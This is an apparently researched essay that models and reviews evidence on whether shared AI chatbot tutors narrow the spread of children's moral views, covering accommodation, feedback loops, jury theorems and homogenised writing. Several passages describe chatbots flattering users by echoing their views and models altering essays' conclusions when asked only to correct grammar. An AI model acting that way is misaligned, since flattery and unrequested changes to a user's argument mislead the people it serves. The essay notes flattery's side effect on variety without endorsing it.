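The variety among tutors has restored one hundredth of the original spread. Even if tutors differed as much as families do, the spread would rise only to 0.82. A link between tutor and home would help much more. If Anna's tutor agreed with her parents and Ben's agreed with his, the spread would stay at 1. A larger effective number of providers is therefore a weak protection by itself, at least while children's choice of chatbot has little to do with their families' morals.

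In this model, a shift in the average is also a poor guide to convergence, because its size is w times the distance between the tutor's view and the cohort's original average. The middle of the typical range for China's new Politics textbooks is a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. If the books' position lay one standard deviation from the students' original average, that shift would imply a weight of 0.15, and the spread would fall by 15 percent. If their position lay three standard deviations away, the same shift would imply a weight of only 0.05, and the spread would fall by 5 percent.

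Real children would not all give their tutors the same weight. Suppose half the cohort gives the tutor's view a weight of 0.4 and the other half ignores it, so the average weight is still 0.2. If the tutor's view matches the cohort's average, the spread falls to 0.82, nearly as far as with equal weights. But if the tutor's view is three standard deviations from the average, the spread rises slightly, to 1.02, because the tutor pulls one half of the cohort away from the other. Something like this may be why the spread grew among people who talked to the consequences chatbot. Families that react against a tutor would widen the gap further.

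Current models are probably fairly close to the average on most everyday questions, judging by the value profiles Huang and colleagues compared. So uneven influence would usually soften the narrowing, and would reverse it only on questions where the models' answers are unusual.

### What the tutor replaces

So far, the tutor's fifth of the influence has replaced sources that matched the child's own background. But before chatbots, that fifth might have come from someone quite different, such as a teacher the family had never met. The size of the fall depends heavily on whose influence the tutor replaces.

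| Who had the tutor's fifth of the influence before | Spread before | Spread after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, or teachers who share the home's views | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Teachers as varied as families, but unrelated to the child's home | 0.82 | 0.80 | 3% |
| One source common to everyone, such as a national textbook | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |

In the middle row, the human teachers had already done most of the narrowing. Each pulled children away from their families' views, and although the teachers pulled in different directions, the mixing left the cohort less varied than its families. A uniform tutor that replaces them has little variation left to remove. In the bottom row, it has none left to remove within the country, though differences between countries could still shrink.

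I suspect all three rows describe some children. The top row fits the children of the Saudi parents who worried about religious questions going to chatbots, since those children would otherwise have asked someone at home. A pupil at a large mixed school who asks a chatbot instead of the history teacher is closer to the middle row. The usage figures from Pew and the OECD can't show which row a child belongs in, because they measure how often young people use chatbots, not whom they would otherwise have asked. A survey on whom they would otherwise have asked would be more useful for studying convergence than another count of users.

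### How narrowing affects dissenters

A fall in spread from 1 to 0.80 removes most of the people with unusual views. If views follow a bell curve, about 4.6 percent of people are more than two standard deviations from the average. After the spread falls to 0.80, the same distance equals 2.5 of the new standard deviations, and only 1.2 percent of people are that far out, a drop of nearly three-quarters. The share of people more than three of the original standard deviations from the average falls from about 27 in 10,000 to about 2.

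Before the change, about a quarter of school classes of thirty would have had no pupil whose views were more than two standard deviations from the average. Afterwards, more than two-thirds would have none by the same cutoff. Most pupils would not notice, since their own views would have moved only a little.

These figures assume the worst case in the table. If the tutor replaces teachers whose views were unrelated to those held at home, the share of dissenters falls only from 1.5 to 1.2 percent.

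The bell curve is also an assumption, and so is the idea that children at its edges give the tutor as much weight as everyone else does. A child from a strict religious community might use chatbots less or trust them less, which would leave more dissenters. But there is a little evidence against this. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, the people who started furthest from the model's own leaning tended to move furthest, as they would if everyone gave it the same weight.

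### Tutors that move towards the child

Everything above assumes that the tutor gives every child the same answer. Many chatbots instead show *accommodation*, the tendency to move their stated view towards the user's. Let s be the fraction of the distance that the tutor travels from its default view to the child's own. The spread then becomes:

spread = 1 − w(1 − s)

Suppose Anna and Ben rate how wrong it is to break a promise to help a friend, on the scale from 0 to 10. Without the tutor's influence, Anna would say 7 and Ben 3. The tutor's default is 5. With w still at 0.2, the results are as follows.

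| What the tutor does | s | View given to Anna and to Ben | Where they end up | Cohort's spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone its default | 0 | 5 and 5 | 6.6 and 3.4 | 0.80 |
| Goes halfway to the child's view | 0.5 | 6 and 4 | 6.8 and 3.2 | 0.90 |
| Agrees with the child | 1 | 7 and 3 | 7 and 3 | 1.00 |
| Exaggerates the child's view by half | 1.5 | 8 and 2 | 7.2 and 2.8 | 1.10 |

So a tutor that flatters children by agreeing with them preserves their disagreements with one another, and one that exaggerates what each child already thinks increases them. People usually, and rightly, consider flattery a fault in chatbots, but here it counteracts the narrowing of moral views.

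*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested how far ten models accommodate political views. The researchers asked about ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For some questions, they wrote two versions that differed only in their loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the three closed ones. When the researchers supplied a short biography that called the user liberal or conservative, the models moved towards that side. A stated ideology had much more effect than the user's race, gender, age or education.

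The result about wording matters most for children, who rarely state an ideology but pick up their family's vocabulary. Anna might ask whether it is wrong to break her word, and Ben whether he can change his plans. If a tutor responds to that difference, each child gets an answer slightly closer to their family's views, even though no one set the tutor up to do this. But the closed models reversed much less often, and the chatbots that most American teenagers use run on closed models.

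A chatbot can also accommodate a child's view only if the child has expressed one. Anna and Ben first got much the same reply because neither had told the chatbot what they thought. Young children often ask moral questions before they have a view, and they will get the default answer. Younger children would then start from a common answer, although older children with firm opinions would keep their differences.

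*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on the size of s in a real conversation. American adults debated one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue against each person's opinion. A control group read a fixed statement of the opposing case. The study recruited 266 people, including the control group. On a five-point scale, people who debated the model changed their opinions by 0.12 points more than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's own stance, measured from what it wrote after the conversation, moved by 1.20 points, or by 1.46 points when it also had information about the person's background and opinions.

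The model and the person began about 3.5 points apart, so the model moved roughly a third of the way toward the person. If children's tutors moved the same share of the way (s = 1/3), the spread in the illustration would fall to 0.87 instead of 0.80.

That probably overstates the role of accommodation. The researchers had assigned the model a position it would not normally defend so firmly, and on average it finished near neutral without changing sides. Some of its movement may have been a return to its default rather than a concession to the user. The experiment also doesn't show that people are hard to influence. People in the control group changed their ratings by about 0.75 points on average, so conversation added little to any effect of reading the opposing case or simply answering twice.

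### Personalisation can work in either direction

Developers are also deliberately building models that accommodate users' values. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) describe a method that represents each user by a profile of value priorities, selects the priorities relevant to a question and steers the answer towards them. They tested it on 1,501 scenarios in which values conflict, using 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey. The answers matched users' values better than they did without personalisation, or when the model was given the person's demographic details or whole profile. The gains varied with people's priorities, so a tutor using this method would preserve some families' views better than others'.

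A tutor that fits its conclusions to the child has a higher s, which protects the spread. But a tutor can also give every child the same conclusion and fit only its arguments to the child, which makes it more persuasive and raises w. If this raised w from 0.2 to 0.3, the spread would fall to 0.70. Parents can't tell which kind of tutor they are buying from the word "personalised" on the label.

*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated group discussions with and without a language model's help. A model personalised to the user's profile affected opinions most. In mixed groups, a neutral, non-personalised model changed the outcome least. In groups of like-minded people, who tend to reinforce one another's opinions and become more extreme, the neutral model moved views back towards the middle. Many people would welcome that, but if it happened in every congregation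 and political group at once, those groups would also become more alike. Because these results come from a simulation, they are more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing what people will do.

A trial of personalised chatbots suggests that personalisation may matter less than repeated use. For *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or used answers from a survey, and others had no personal information. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure, whichever version they used. The trial did not study moral views, but if the same holds for them, the influence a tutor has on all its users could be greater than the effect of tailoring its responses to each one.

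The default can move as well, since providers may retrain their models on what users write.

### Experiments that measured disagreement

The closest real counterpart to the accommodation formula comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of three dollars to send to a stranger or how much of a winner's prize to give to the loser. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either immediately, after talking for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

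Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The more flattering one reduced it by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect. In the formula, w(1 − s) was about 0.21 for the ordinary chatbot and close to 0 for the flattering one, as one would expect if flattery preserves disagreement.

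Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. The researchers were right that it would be flattering, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. But the other 38 percent included points people had not thought of, and these seem to have mattered more. Fifty-four other models, from eight companies, also favoured the user's leaning, most of them slightly less than the ordinary chatbot did.

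There are several reasons for caution about the match with the formula. Conlon and Schwardmann warn in a footnote that the gap between two groups can shrink while the spread across everyone grows, or the reverse. Three of the decisions offered only two options, which exaggerates the effect, and the estimate drops to 0.13 when the researchers replace those choices with people's certainty about them. Some tasks also had correct answers, on which people ought to converge. The effect was not detectably different for the moral tasks, but the study measured choices made minutes after the conversation.

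The largest experiment to report the spread of views found no narrowing. For *DeliberationBench* (2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx recruited 4,088 American adults to talk with one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers gave the models no side to argue. Each person rated a group of related policy proposals from 0 to 10, talked with the model, and rated them again. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. A quarter of the participants were a control group and talked about travel instead of policy.

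The researchers chose these proposals because earlier *deliberative polls* had covered them. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, discusses the proposals in small groups, questions experts who disagree, and then votes again. Hewitt and colleagues treat the resulting change of opinion as a standard of healthy influence. On average, chatbot conversations of about ten minutes moved opinions in similar directions to the polls. About 44 percent of people said the chatbot had changed their views.

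The effect on disagreement was different.

| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the spread of ratings | −0.13 | +0.11 on general politics, +0.10 on chatbot policy |
| Change in the gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The rise in spread from before the conversations to after was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The change in the gap between the parties was not significant either. The safest reading is that talking to the models did not make people's views converge and may have driven them slightly apart.

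Hewitt and colleagues also found no overall difference among the six models in how they changed opinions, although people rated the models' conversations quite differently and liked GPT-5's least. The models differed on one topic, emissions targets, but that difference disappeared after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Six models from six companies therefore had about the same influence, as one would expect if they amounted to few independent sources, but the spread of opinions did not fall.

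Hewitt and colleagues suggest that accommodation could explain this, but they did not test it. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Conlon and Schwardmann's result, in which an ordinary, mildly flattering chatbot brought opposing sides closer. The topics differed, though, and people may defend a party's policy more stubbornly than a decision about three dollars. Alternatively, some people may have barely thought about ranked-choice voting or hydrogen fuel, given a rating near the middle, and moved away from it as they talked the subject over and formed a view, which would have spread the ratings out. Children, who are forming views on nearly everything, might do the same.

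People also make one another's views more alike. In deliberative polls, citizens who spent time with opponents and experts ended up closer together. If chatbots replace that kind of discussion, a generation could be more divided than it otherwise would be, even though everyone consulted the same few models.

Neither experiment measured moral outlooks, but Rahman and colleagues did measure value priorities, and their data show one kind of narrowing. They split each person's profile of values into its direction, meaning which values the person ranks above which, and its magnitude, meaning how sharply the person ranks them. Two people might both put caring for others above success, one by a wide margin and the other only slightly. In the task after the conversation, people who had talked with a model differed less from one another in magnitude than the comparison group did, by an amount equal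 to 39 percent of the original spread, but they had not become detectably more alike in direction.

A cohort that changed in this way would keep its disagreements but have fewer members with unusually strong or weak feelings about them. I would not rely much on this result yet. The effect did not appear straight after the conversation, when the average shift was largest. The spread of whole profiles in the comparison group rose over the same period, which explains part of the difference between the groups. With 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate change in direction.

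All these experiments lasted an hour or so at most, and none involved children. They are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, and their results conflict on direction. But a chatbot designed to moderate opinions, like the one Teng and colleagues built, would narrow a cohort's range of views if it worked on everyone.

### Whether alike wording means alike values

Research on what people write with AI gives a much gloomier impression than these experiments do. In their review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe a loop in which models favour common patterns, people absorb those patterns, and their writing becomes training data for later models. They cite an experiment in which Indian participants wrote about subjects such as food with a model's help. The participants' essays became more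 like Americans' and lost details of local ritual and custom.

Other studies point the same way. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people who wrote with a model produced more similar argumentative essays, and people who got story ideas from one wrote better stories that were more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that essays can improve in quality while becoming alike in structure, and that someone who assesses only quality, as a teacher might, can't detect the similarity.

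But people can write alike and still disagree. Sourati and a different group of colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found, according to the same summary, that style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. If Anna and Ben both ask a chatbot to polish their essays on promises, the essays may end up with similar phrasing but opposite conclusions.

Some measures of similarity blur this distinction. Many studies turn each text into a list of numbers and calculate how closely the lists match. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that the result reflects how long the texts are before it reflects how alike they are. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one model's replies to different people had a similarity of nearly 0.9 by this kind of measure, while the people's own messages to it scored only about 0.5. Part of that difference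 may come from length. Regardless, the people's own advice showed no sign of becoming more alike.

However, AI can also change an essay's conclusion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 adults to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. Essays by people who had the model write much of the text were almost 70 percent more likely to stay neutral. But people chose how heavily to use the model, and those with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

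Their second test avoids that problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had three companies' models revise them using an expert's comments. The students' revisions had been small and had gone in many directions, but all three companies' models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In the corrected essay, the conclusion was that America was not ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

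That student's opinion in 2021 was unaffected. Heavy users in the essay experiment were also more likely to say that the result was not in their own voice, so they could apparently still tell what they thought from what they had handed in. But people sometimes come to believe what they have written. In their review, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote a post with a model built to favour one side, and their answers to a later survey also leaned that way. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same happens over years of homework with a model that only leans toward the middle. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani also note the lack of long-term studies.

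Uniform writing can also matter even if no writer changes their mind. Children learn what their classmates think partly by reading and listening to them. If Anna believes that a promise must be kept whatever happens, but a chatbot turns her essay into a balanced account of both sides, a classmate who privately agrees with her can't tell from the essay that she shares their view.

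## Feedback between models and successive generations

If the chatbot's version of Anna's essay ends up in the training data for a later model, that model may repeat the essay's reasoning to her younger cousins. Anna may also become a parent or a teacher and pass on what she learned. A small effect on one cohort could therefore grow through the models, the people, or both.

The models change much faster. A provider may retrain its models dozens of times before Anna has a ten-year-old of her own.

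### Hearing your own opinion as new evidence

Suppose Ben and many other children tell a chatbot that friends come first. The provider trains the next version on these conversations, which then gives Ben the same answer. He takes this as a second opinion, although it is partly based on what he said.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of loop mathematically. It defines lock-in as a state in which a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade or vanish. In the model, N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, all try to estimate the same unknown number over a series of rounds. The people don't talk to one another.

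1. Every agent measures the number, with some random error, and adds the result to its earlier measurements.
2. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs into one. It discounts the confidence of each person's belief by a factor λ₁, the AI's trust in that person.
3. Each person combines their own measurements with the AI's belief, discounting its confidence by a factor λ₂, the person's trust in the AI.

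Confidence here is defined so that ten independent and equally good measurements give ten times the confidence of one. In step 3, people mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, even though it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from the result, and they count it again.

The damage depends on the product (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where N is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust levels between the people and the AI. With 100 people, one AI and both trust levels at 0.1, the product is 1. If each person holds one unit of confidence, the AI counts a tenth of a unit from each, for a total of 10. Each person then counts a tenth of those 10 units and gets back one unit, the same amount they started with. Slightly different trust levels give very different results.

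| Both trust levels | What one unit comes back as | After 20 trips round the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 45 |

When the product is below 1, the echoes fade and new measurements eventually outweigh them. When it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so people become increasingly certain of whatever the early measurements indicated. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's belief settles on the true value with probability 1 if the product is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is higher. When they ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time.

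### Trust and the number of users

This threshold looks low for a popular chatbot. With a million users, trust levels of just over 0.001 would be enough to pass it.

But a model with a million users need not give each of them as much weight as a model with a hundred would. Qiu and colleagues accept in a footnote that people lower their trust as a group grows, since a poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI's trust works the same way and shrinks in proportion to the number of users, so that λ₁ = 1/(N − 1). The number of users then cancels out:

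(N − 1) × 1/(N − 1) × λ₂ = λ₂

The product now exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI's belief more than their own. When λ₂ is 0.11, the product is also 0.11, whether there are a hundred users or a hundred million. A seven-year-old might trust a tutor's beliefs more than their own for a while, but a sixteen-year-old with firm opinions probably would not.

The version with shrinking trust seems closer to how training works, at least for the content of a model's answers. If twice as many people express the same mixture of views, the average view in the data stays the same. Fixed trust would fit a model whose answers supported the majority's view more firmly as its number of users grew. Nobody seems to have measured either trust level for a real chatbot.

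Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, studied a similar loop in which the AI's weights on its users always add up to 1. People average the AI's output with their friends' beliefs, and the AI keeps retraining on everyone's beliefs. Fast retraining causes problems even without runaway confidence. Members of a majority group mostly hear one another, which already gives their views too much influence, and an AI that closely tracks current opinion feeds that distortion back to people. Above a certain retraining speed, no range of training weights reliably makes people's beliefs more accurate than they would be without the AI.

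That model can't show whether AI narrows a population's views, because the people in it always end up agreeing, with or without AI. They keep averaging their views without giving any lasting weight to the views they started with.

### When there is no true value to find

The lock-in theorem also needs changing before it applies to Anna's promise, because it is about whether a group finds the true value. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have a true value, and if there isn't one, a group can't settle on a false value. Even philosophers who think there is one would struggle to say what counts as an unbiased measurement of it.

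The theorem also isn't about variety. The people in the model all measure the same number, so they end up agreeing both above and below the threshold, and below it they agree on the true value.

The model is more relevant to children's moral views if we assume that each child's own experience points to a different value, depending on family and temperament, and that the AI has no experience of its own. Call the product R. In the long run, the confidence that comes back to a child through the AI is R times the child's total confidence, and the child's own experience supplies the remaining share, 1 − R. Because the AI's part is the same for everyone, the spread of views is 1 − R times what it would be without the AI.

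If R is 0.2, the spread falls to 0.80, as it did in the simple one-cohort model when the tutor had a fifth of the influence. If R is 1 or more, all disagreement eventually disappears. The threshold is the same as before, but it now separates lasting disagreement from unanimity, and views narrow even when R is well below it.

### A simulated population and a year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that saw the group's opinions and announced its own. In one run, the people debated whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. Their opinions started in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were close together near one end of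 the scale. Debates on the other three topics also ended in near-agreement at one extreme or the other.

The instructions made that outcome more likely. They required the authority to adopt one of the existing opinions, and told the simulated people that the authority had expertise. They also told these people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex, which would have made it hard for anyone who had come to see both sides to say so.

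The researchers then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, which holds about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over roughly a year. They used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation, then arranged the concepts in a tree, with related ones on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity was how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

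Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in users' messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Stronger evidence comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates may be an effect of the switch. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three switches the researchers could test.

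They also followed the heaviest users, between 181 and 272 people depending on the measure, and controlled for each user's identity, the date, the language and the length of conversations. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two. The drop on the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

Even a reliable fall would not show that the loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and any of them could change what people ask about. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur, and call for randomised experiments. The measure also records only which subjects people write about, so it can't show whether people writing about the same subject agree.

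Later studies of chat logs add to the doubts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat's users with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found enough differences to warn that results from WildChat may not hold for the average chatbot user. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found that people settle into their own ways of phrasing requests with use, and that different people's phrasing does not become more alike.

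### Mixed groups of people and machines

A few experiments have put people and language models in the same network. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, arranged 25 positions in a grid and asked whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Each participant saw the statements at neighbouring positions, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and reworded it. A new participant then took over the position, and the process ran for eight rounds.

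The researchers scored each statement as 1, 0 or −1 and measured polarisation by the variance of these scores, which was close to 1 at the start. It fell to 0.45 in the network of people, 0.20 in the mixed network and an average of 0.36 in networks of xAI's Grok.

The mixed network's low figure may be due to chance. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and the two results differ by 0.25. They ran the Grok network 21 times, and the reported margin of error implies that single runs typically landed about 0.3 from the average. The task also made agreement more likely, because the researchers asked Grok for the group's likely opinion. When they asked for Grok's own opinion instead, polarisation ended at 0.57.

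*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a related experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while networks of humans and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity. If moral views behave like stories, a generation whose members also argue with one another would be less likely to lose diversity than one whose members only consult chatbots.

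### What simulated people cannot show

Simulations are much cheaper than experiments on people, but their results depend heavily on which model simulates the people. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran the same simulation with six models. Ten copies of a model, each with its own short character description and opinion, discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. The spread of opinions started at 0.47 and ended between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on the model.

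The researchers also ran a version in which the copies answered the same survey every round without communicating. Results for four of the models show why this comparison matters.

| Model playing the people | Final spread with discussion | Final spread without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

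The Claude Opus 5 characters agreed just as much without discussion as with it, so their agreement is not evidence that talking brought them together. The Claude Sonnet 5 characters ended up further apart with discussion than without it.

Grisold and Schneider's simulation of group discussions, *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, has a similar weakness. The correlations between its three models' results on individual statements were only 0.30 to 0.38. The simulated people also remembered only their last four encounters, whereas a real child may remember for decades what a grandmother said about a broken promise.

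Simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible and which assumptions produce it. They can't measure what matters most here, such as how much a nine-year-old trusts a tutor or whether that trust lasts through adolescence. Experiments with real people can at least imitate generations by using transmission chains, in which each participant learns from what the previous one produced. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces this method back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Such chains have shown how languages and music change as people pass them on, but each participant has already had a full upbringing outside the experiment.

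### When today's children become parents

The table shows how much narrowing could build up across human generations if a shared tutor always cut a cohort's spread of moral views to 0.80 of what it would otherwise have been. That cohort's children would grow up in less varied homes, and the tutor would narrow their views again. The cumulative effect depends on how closely children would follow their parents' views without a tutor. The rest of the variation in their views comes from temperament, friends and experience, and the table is based on the assumption that this part stays constant.

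| Correlation between parents' and children's views without a tutor | First generation | Second | Third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (children copy their parents) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0 (parents make no difference) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The narrowing eventually levels off unless copying is perfect. With a correlation of 0.5, nearly all of it happens in the first generation. Real families are probably much closer to the lower rows than to the top one, because the influence of the childhood home seems to fade.

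Growing trust in the tutor would be more dangerous. Parents who grew up with a tutor may be more willing to let it answer their children's questions, and teachers who trained with one may rely on it more in class. If the tutor's share of the influence rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4 over three generations, the spread would fall to 0.80, 0.67 and 0.56, even with a correlation of 0.5. Fresh variety could also shrink if children's friends and books came to reflect the tutor's views.

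The tutor's design would matter too. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who shared one model. Diversity fell and then levelled off, and it fell faster and further when the model kept retraining on the authors' output. In a version where the model adapted to individual authors, full personalisation preserved about three times as much diversity as no personalisation. The simulation used abstract features of language, so it is better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of any effect on morals.

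But personalisation could slow moral change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled assistants that learn their users' values from past behaviour and pull the users back towards them. Because each user is pulled towards their own past values, this does not by itself make people alike, but it makes them slower to adapt when circumstances change. If society's norms also follow the average citizen, the norms change more slowly too, which the researchers call "double stagnation".

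In Tomašev and colleagues' model, with the default settings and norms that respond to people as fast as people respond to norms, society moves at a third of the pace that outside conditions would set, compared with half without the assistants' influence. These figures depend on the chosen settings, and nobody has measured the real ones. Tomašev and colleagues also tried adding values set by the developer, which more closely resemble a shared tutor's default answers. These values pulled distinct communities towards a common centre even when people had little influence on one another.

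Parents also need practice to pass on moral views. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models a similar problem at work, where beginners learn from experienced colleagues what manuals don't explain, and later teach it to others. If AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn, the next generation of experts may have less to teach. Anna's parents can explain why people should keep promises because they have argued about it many times, with their own parents and with each other. If Anna takes such questions to a chatbot instead, she may still agree with her parents as an adult but find it harder to explain why to her own child.

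## How varied judgement helps a group correct its errors

The loss of variety might do little harm if a whole generation came to share a moral view that was right. But if the view was wrong, people who had all learned it from the same source might not notice the error. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have studied when variety helps a group find its mistakes. Most of their arguments predate chatbots, and each depends on conditions that moral disagreement may not meet.

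### Independent judges

In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published a result now called the jury theorem. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. With eleven such voters the figure is 92.2 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as the group grows. But if all the voters copy one source that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right 70 percent of the time, however large the group.

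The theorem assumes that a question has a correct answer and that voters do better than chance at finding it. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers. If three independent voters are each right only 30 percent of the time, their majority is right 21.6 percent of the time. In a society where most people share a prejudice, counting more votes can make the result worse.

A shared tutor mainly threatens independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who vote in secret and have never met can still make the same mistakes, because they saw the same evidence or learned the same concepts. A simple formula shows how much this matters when people each guess a number and take the average:

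effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Averaging partly cancels independent errors but not shared ones.

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

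With a correlation of only 0.1, a million people are equivalent to about ten independent judges, and a hundred people to about nine. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for moral judgements, before or since chatbots. It was certainly above zero in earlier generations, whose members shared churches and textbooks.

### When a good source makes a group worse

If a tutor gives better answers than most people would reach alone, copying it makes each child more accurate, but the group can still become less accurate. The encyclopedia entry mentions a classical model in which people sometimes copy an "opinion leader". Suppose a very large group votes on many questions. People who judge for themselves are right 70 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the tutor is right 90 percent of the time.

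| Share of people who copy the tutor | Share of people who are right when the tutor is right | Share who are right when the tutor is wrong | How often the average person is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 70% | Almost always |
| 20% | 76% | 56% | 74% | Almost always |
| 40% | 82% | 42% | 78% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

Copying makes the average person more accurate in every row, so Ben would be sensible to copy the tutor. But the majority can correct the tutor's mistakes only until about 29 percent of people copy it. Beyond that, the majority is wrong whenever the tutor is.

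The tutor's mistakes probably fall on hard questions, where people also do worse by themselves. If unaided people are right only 55 percent of the time on those questions, the majority starts to repeat the tutor's errors once about 9 percent of people copy the tutor. But a group without a tutor would also be right less often than "almost always", because its members would share some other influences. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem with more defensible conditions, in which large groups can be wrong but still do better than small ones.

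Variety also helps before anyone votes, because people who have learned from different sources have more to tell one another. A good discussion leaves each of them knowing more, even if they end up disagreeing less. A tutor that sets out several views in one reply gives each child some of that benefit directly, but children who have all read the same reply have little to tell one another.

### Different ways of searching

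Groups may also solve problems better when their members think in different ways. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated teams searching for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle. Each team member was a simple program with three step lengths between 1 and 12. A program with the steps 1, 4 and 11 checked one place ahead, then four, then eleven, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When none of its steps helped, the next program continued from there, and the team stopped when no member could find a higher value.

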